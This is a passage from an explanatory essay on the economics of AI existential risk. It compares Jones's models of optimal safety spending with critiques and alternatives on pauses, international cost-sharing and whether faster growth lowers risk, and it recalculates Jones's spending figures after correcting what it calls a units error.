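Jones's figure of 6 comes from how people treat real risks. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, which they set at 1. Their results imply that people today consume 47,000 times as much. If the unit is dollars, subsistence costs a dollar a year, and at γ = 1.5 a year of life is worth about $20 million. Raising subsistence to $500 a year would lift the 0.28 percent cutoff to about 6 percent. They vary growth, discounting and γ in their tables, but not the subsistence level, which accounts for most of their disagreement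 with Jones about immediate extinction.

Growiec and Prettner's treatment of delayed danger is more useful. In Jones's one-time gamble, a society that survives adoption is safe from AI forever. Growiec and Prettner let the hazard continue, for example because a booming economy slowly poisons its environment and the AI won't change course. If the yearly danger rises with the logarithm of consumption, their planner with γ = 1.5 essentially never accepts AI. Growth then also brings extinction closer, and because utility is bounded, the extra consumption doesn't make up for the added risk.

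Growiec and Prettner also reply to Jones's point about medicine, less successfully. They treat longer lives as a reduction in the background risk of human extinction from causes such as asteroids and pandemics. Natural extinction risks are tiny, perhaps one in several hundred thousand a year, so removing them could not compensate for a dangerous AI. But Jones's cures prevent ordinary deaths, and about one person in a hundred dies each year in his model. Growiec and Prettner's welfare function does not include individual mortality, so it gives no weight to preventing those deaths.

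Their other calculation assumes that nobody can stop AI and estimates how much consumption would be worth giving up for safety. With log utility and 30 percent growth, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life lowers this only to 80 percent. The sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because, at 30 percent growth, an eightfold cut in consumption sets people back only about seven years.

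## How much should society spend, or how long should it wait, to make AI safer?

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Jones begins his 2025 paper with this example because many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least that large. He admits that nobody chose 4 percent as the right amount. In 2020 he, Hall and the economist Peter Klenow had estimated that Americans would pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44 percent of them.

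His second rough calculation uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than American GDP per person, about $85,000 a year. People could spread the payment over the years before the danger arrives, so Jones suggests about 5 percent of GDP a year for two decades as a fair price for removing the whole risk. To value a smaller reduction, he needs a model of how spending reduces risk.

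### The spending rule

The planner can no longer refuse AI, only choose how much of each person's income, y, to spend on safety. If that amount is x, the person consumes c = y − x. After a period of T years, humanity faces a one-time extinction risk δ(x), which falls as spending rises. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a total utility of V, and β discounts that utility to the present. The planner maximizes

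u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV.

Another dollar for safety costs u′(c) in lost consumption and adds −δ′(x) × βV in expected life. The planner spends until the two are equal. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c).

Here η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The last term is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones divides $10 million by $56,000, American consumption per person in 2023, and gets about 180. For the other two terms he picks low numbers, an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent. The product, 0.01 × 1% × 180, is 1.8 percent, his lower bound for the share of GDP to spend.

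### Sixteen percent of GDP

The full model lets effectiveness change with the amount spent:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as the total spending of N people rises. Jones chooses α based on ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on safety. In his baseline, a one-time risk of 1 percent arrives after 10 years, and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent.

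With γ = 2 and no concern for future generations, the planner spends 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is only 0.5 percent, the best share is 8.3 percent. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share is 5.9 percent. When Jones adds a modest concern for the future by counting one more generation, equal in number to people alive today, the share rises to 29.5 percent.

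More effective safety research can lower optimal spending. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, optimal spending falls from 15.8 to 12.5 percent of GDP, because the planner removes most of that risk sooner and further spending has little left to reduce. Optimal spending is also lower, at 7.2 percent of GDP, if a year's GDP would remove only 20 percent, because each dollar achieves so little.

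Since nobody knows these numbers, Jones draws them at random 10 million times. The one-time risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The planner spends an average of 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs, with at least 1 percent in 65 percent of them and nothing in 33 percent. When the one-time risk can be as high as 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent.

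The planner spends nothing when the first dollar for safety is worth less than a dollar of consumption. Jones approximates this condition as

ξ × T × WTP < 1,

where WTP is what people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline it is 0.6, and 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If research were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero.

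### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The 15.8 percent figure fails a simple check. Paying that share for ten years costs each person 1.58 years of consumption and lowers the extinction risk by a third of a percentage point. After discounting, Jones treats the life a person has left when the danger arrives as worth about 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth only 0.4 years, about a quarter of what the program costs.

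Jones's formula has a units error. The planner gives up consumption for ten years, but Jones measures the value of life against one year's consumption, so the formula counts ten years of safety research and only one year of its cost. The rough rule has the same problem, and its 1.8 percent becomes 0.18 percent a year when society spreads the spending over a decade. T should drop out of the test for zero spending, which reduces the baseline result from 3 to 0.3.

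The table shows the optimum recalculated to include all ten years of cost. The first-column values for risks of 5 and 10 percent come from Jones's formula, but he did not report those cases.

| Case | Jones's formula, share of GDP | With ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
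| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | 40% | 15.8% |

For a ten-year period, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's baseline answer is right for a 10 percent risk. His conclusion therefore still holds for anyone who accepts the survey of AI researchers he cites, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent depending on the question, but a 1 percent risk is not enough to support it, as he claims it is. With the correction, the share of simulation runs with no spending rises from 33 percent to roughly 85 percent, or to about half when the risk can reach 10 percent.

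Jones used the same calibration in slides from August 2025. His conclusion about spending 1 percent of GDP remains in the abstract of the final version, a chapter in the National Bureau of Economic Research volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

### What would the money buy?

The effectiveness of safety spending matters as much as the risk, but Jones has no measurements of it. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) asked how much a dollar reduces the risk, and noted that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse. If some research described as safety work speeds up dangerous systems, the effectiveness of that research could be negative, which Jones's formula rules out.

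Danial Lashkari, an economist at the New York Fed, raises a related problem in his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025). During Covid, people knew what they were giving up and which deaths they were trying to prevent, but it is less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison and puts American spending on it at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP. He also points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk would affect AI development, so the planner cannot choose safety spending separately from the pace of AI.

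Actual spending is far lower. The software engineer Stephen McAleese estimated from grant databases that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing AI's existential risk, according to DT Next's *Future-proofing* (2025), a syndicated New York Times article. That is 0.03 percent of the roughly $300 billion a year that 1 percent of American GDP would provide. Grant databases probably miss much of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, but even ten times the estimate would be only about 0.3 percent of that $300 billion.

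Even a very small reduction in extinction risk would justify existing AI safety budgets. If each of 340 million American lives is worth $7.5 million when the danger arrives, spending $100 million a year for a decade pays off if it lowers the risk by one chance in 2.5 million. Spending $300 billion a year for a decade would have to lower it by about 0.12 percentage points, or roughly an eighth of a 1 percent risk.

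Jones's baseline curve implies surprisingly little benefit from small budgets. On that curve, the first billion dollars lowers the risk by only about one chance in nine million, so even McAleese's total would fail the test. Early money is assumed to be barely more productive than the next trillion dollars. In practice, funders would presumably start with the most promising work, so a few billion dollars could be a good investment even where optimal spending in the corrected model is zero.

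At very high spending, the curve probably overstates how well society could use the money. In the model, a year's GDP has the same effect whether society spends it over one year or ten, but researchers take years to train and some experiments depend on earlier results. If spending rose 3,000-fold, there would soon be too few people who knew how to use the money.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley work from a list of projects to propose a ten-year American program, costing less than $400 billion, against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. Up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest would go to pandemic defenses, such as vaccine research and a network that searches wastewater for new pathogens.

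They assume the whole program would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. This would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 percent. By the same calculation, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

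The 0.1-point figure is a judgment, as Jones's effectiveness figures are, but Shulman and Thornley's argument rests on much weaker assumptions. They count the full cost up front, use a low value of life and give no weight to future generations, yet still find that the benefits exceed the costs. Their argument supports spending perhaps ten times McAleese's figure on AI, but gives little support to spending thousands of times as much.

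### Who would pay?

Judith Chevalier, a Yale economist, accepts that society should invest much more but doubts that governments value protection from extinction as highly as Jones does. In her comment, *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), she estimates that about $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defense cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 12 in a million. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's figure. At her value, even his uncorrected baseline would justify no spending.

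People may place a high value on survival even when their government spends little to protect it. In a survey Chevalier cites, 60 percent of American adults wanted asteroid defense to be a top priority for NASA. She suggests that voters struggle to judge whether a government is spending enough to guard against a very unlikely disaster. They would find this even harder with AI, because experts disagree about the probability of disaster.

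Countries also have a reason to let others pay for safety, since an American program that prevents extinction protects everyone. Chevalier worries more that if the United States slows its own AI development, poorer countries eager for growth might take additional risks. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate, a $1 trillion project that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries sharing the bill.

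The same problem arises between companies. A developer that delays a product to test it bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. Jones's single planner doesn't face this conflict, but Jones says that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient. He raises the possibility of taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would also slow AI down a little.

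In *I think we will be ok*, written after the conference where Jones presented his paper, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. He doesn't expect such a slowdown, because AI is too valuable.

### When does a pause pay?

Tom Houlden's forum post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) adds pauses to Jones's earlier model of AI adoption. Houlden first lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year without AI. For a planner with nearly logarithmic utility, this shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15, because turning the AI off no longer stops growth. With γ = 2, 10 percent annual growth with AI and a 1 percent annual extinction risk, his setup implies that the planner should turn the AI on only if the discount rate is above 7 percent.

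Jones considers a six-month pause before an AI that would produce 30 percent growth with a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. Safety research during the pause lowers the annual risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In his best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent. In most cases it slightly lowers that value, because people wait longer for the growth and the planner discounts what comes later.

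Longer pauses look better than Houlden first thought. In his original table, they were worthwhile only when risk fell quickly and the planner had either nearly logarithmic utility or a low discount rate. In August 2025 he announced that his code had been finding the best nearby answer and missing better ones further away. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the table left out.

Solving Houlden's model for γ = 2 gives a best pause of about 14 years if the annual risk falls by 10 percent for each year of waiting and the discount rate is 2 percent. That pause raises welfare by only 1 percent, and pauses a few years shorter or longer do almost as well. At a 4 percent discount rate, the best pause is five or six years and the gain is about 0.2 percent. The model leaves out the people who would die while waiting, so these pauses would look worse if AI also cured diseases.

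He also assumes that humanity is safe from AI during the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) drops that assumption. A lab that stops advancing still has its existing systems, and these continue to pose some danger, w, each month. Safety research reduces the danger by a fraction m a month. After a pause of d months, the lab has added

w × (1 − e^(−md))/m

to the total hazard, but everything it does later is safer. If research reduces the danger by 5 percent a month, a 12-month pause adds about nine months' worth of today's exposure. It pays off if the danger still ahead is more than 20 times today's monthly danger. If research achieves nothing, the pause only adds risk.

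Rivals make long pauses harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between two AI developers and estimates how long the trailing developer would need to catch up if it resumed work. After both sides observe a pause for two years, this time falls from 12 months to less than 6 because computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to catch a cheater.

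### Learning before it is too late

Waiting can also give society time to learn how dangerous a technology is. Suppose a company's new product would earn $1 billion a year but has a 10 percent chance of causing $30 billion of permanent damage, and a year of tests would show whether it will. Waiting costs $1 billion in lost earnings but avoids an expected loss of $3 billion. If the company could undo the damage by withdrawing the product, there would be much less reason to wait.

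Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, build a model of this kind in which many industries can adopt a risky technology and society learns about its harms over time. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. In the published version, faster growth is a reason for more delay when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A more powerful technology then brings larger losses if society adopts it before learning that it is harmful. Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear some of the damage.

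Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm, and nobody would survive to learn from it, so the lessons would have to come from laboratory tests, weaker systems and accidents that people survive. If some dangers appear only when millions of people use a system, researchers will learn less by keeping it in the laboratory, and a limited release may be more informative than a complete pause.

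### Can faster growth be safer?

Delay has another drawback if the world is already dangerous. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up technology typically lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the danger for a while. One reason is that humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries an annual risk of 0.1 percent and lasts 100 years, the total risk is 9.5 percent. Passing through it twice as fast cuts this to 4.9 percent.

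The other reason is that richer people give up more consumption for safety, as in Jones's own work on the value of life. Risk may therefore follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising as dangerous technologies appear and falling later as people spend more on controlling them. According to the abstract of the paper's newest version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high."

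This argument works best for dangers that continue year after year. The new version in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) separates such "state risk" from "transition risk," which comes from the experiments needed to reach more advanced technology. Running the same experiments sooner leaves their total risk unchanged. If experimenting twice as fast more than doubles the danger, faster growth makes the transition riskier. Jones's one-time gamble on AI is entirely a transition risk, so speed alone doesn't reduce it.

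Faster AI could still help by ending other dangers sooner. Shulman and Thornley use estimates of a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 3 percent existential risk from engineered pandemics over a century, which together come to about 0.08 percent a year. Even if AI would end both dangers immediately, delaying it by a year would lower the total risk as long as safety research in that year cut a 10 percent AI risk to below about 9.9 percent. The case for hurrying is stronger for someone who thinks AI is very safe or that a year of research would achieve almost nothing.

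Critics have also questioned whether wealth would bring safety. In an earlier version by Aschenbrenner alone, danger depends on consumption. *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains the philosopher David Thorstad's reply that the worst risks probably come from new technology. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about that version, relayed Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats safety policy as one collective decision by the whole world. Competing companies and countries may become richer without getting better at restraining one another.
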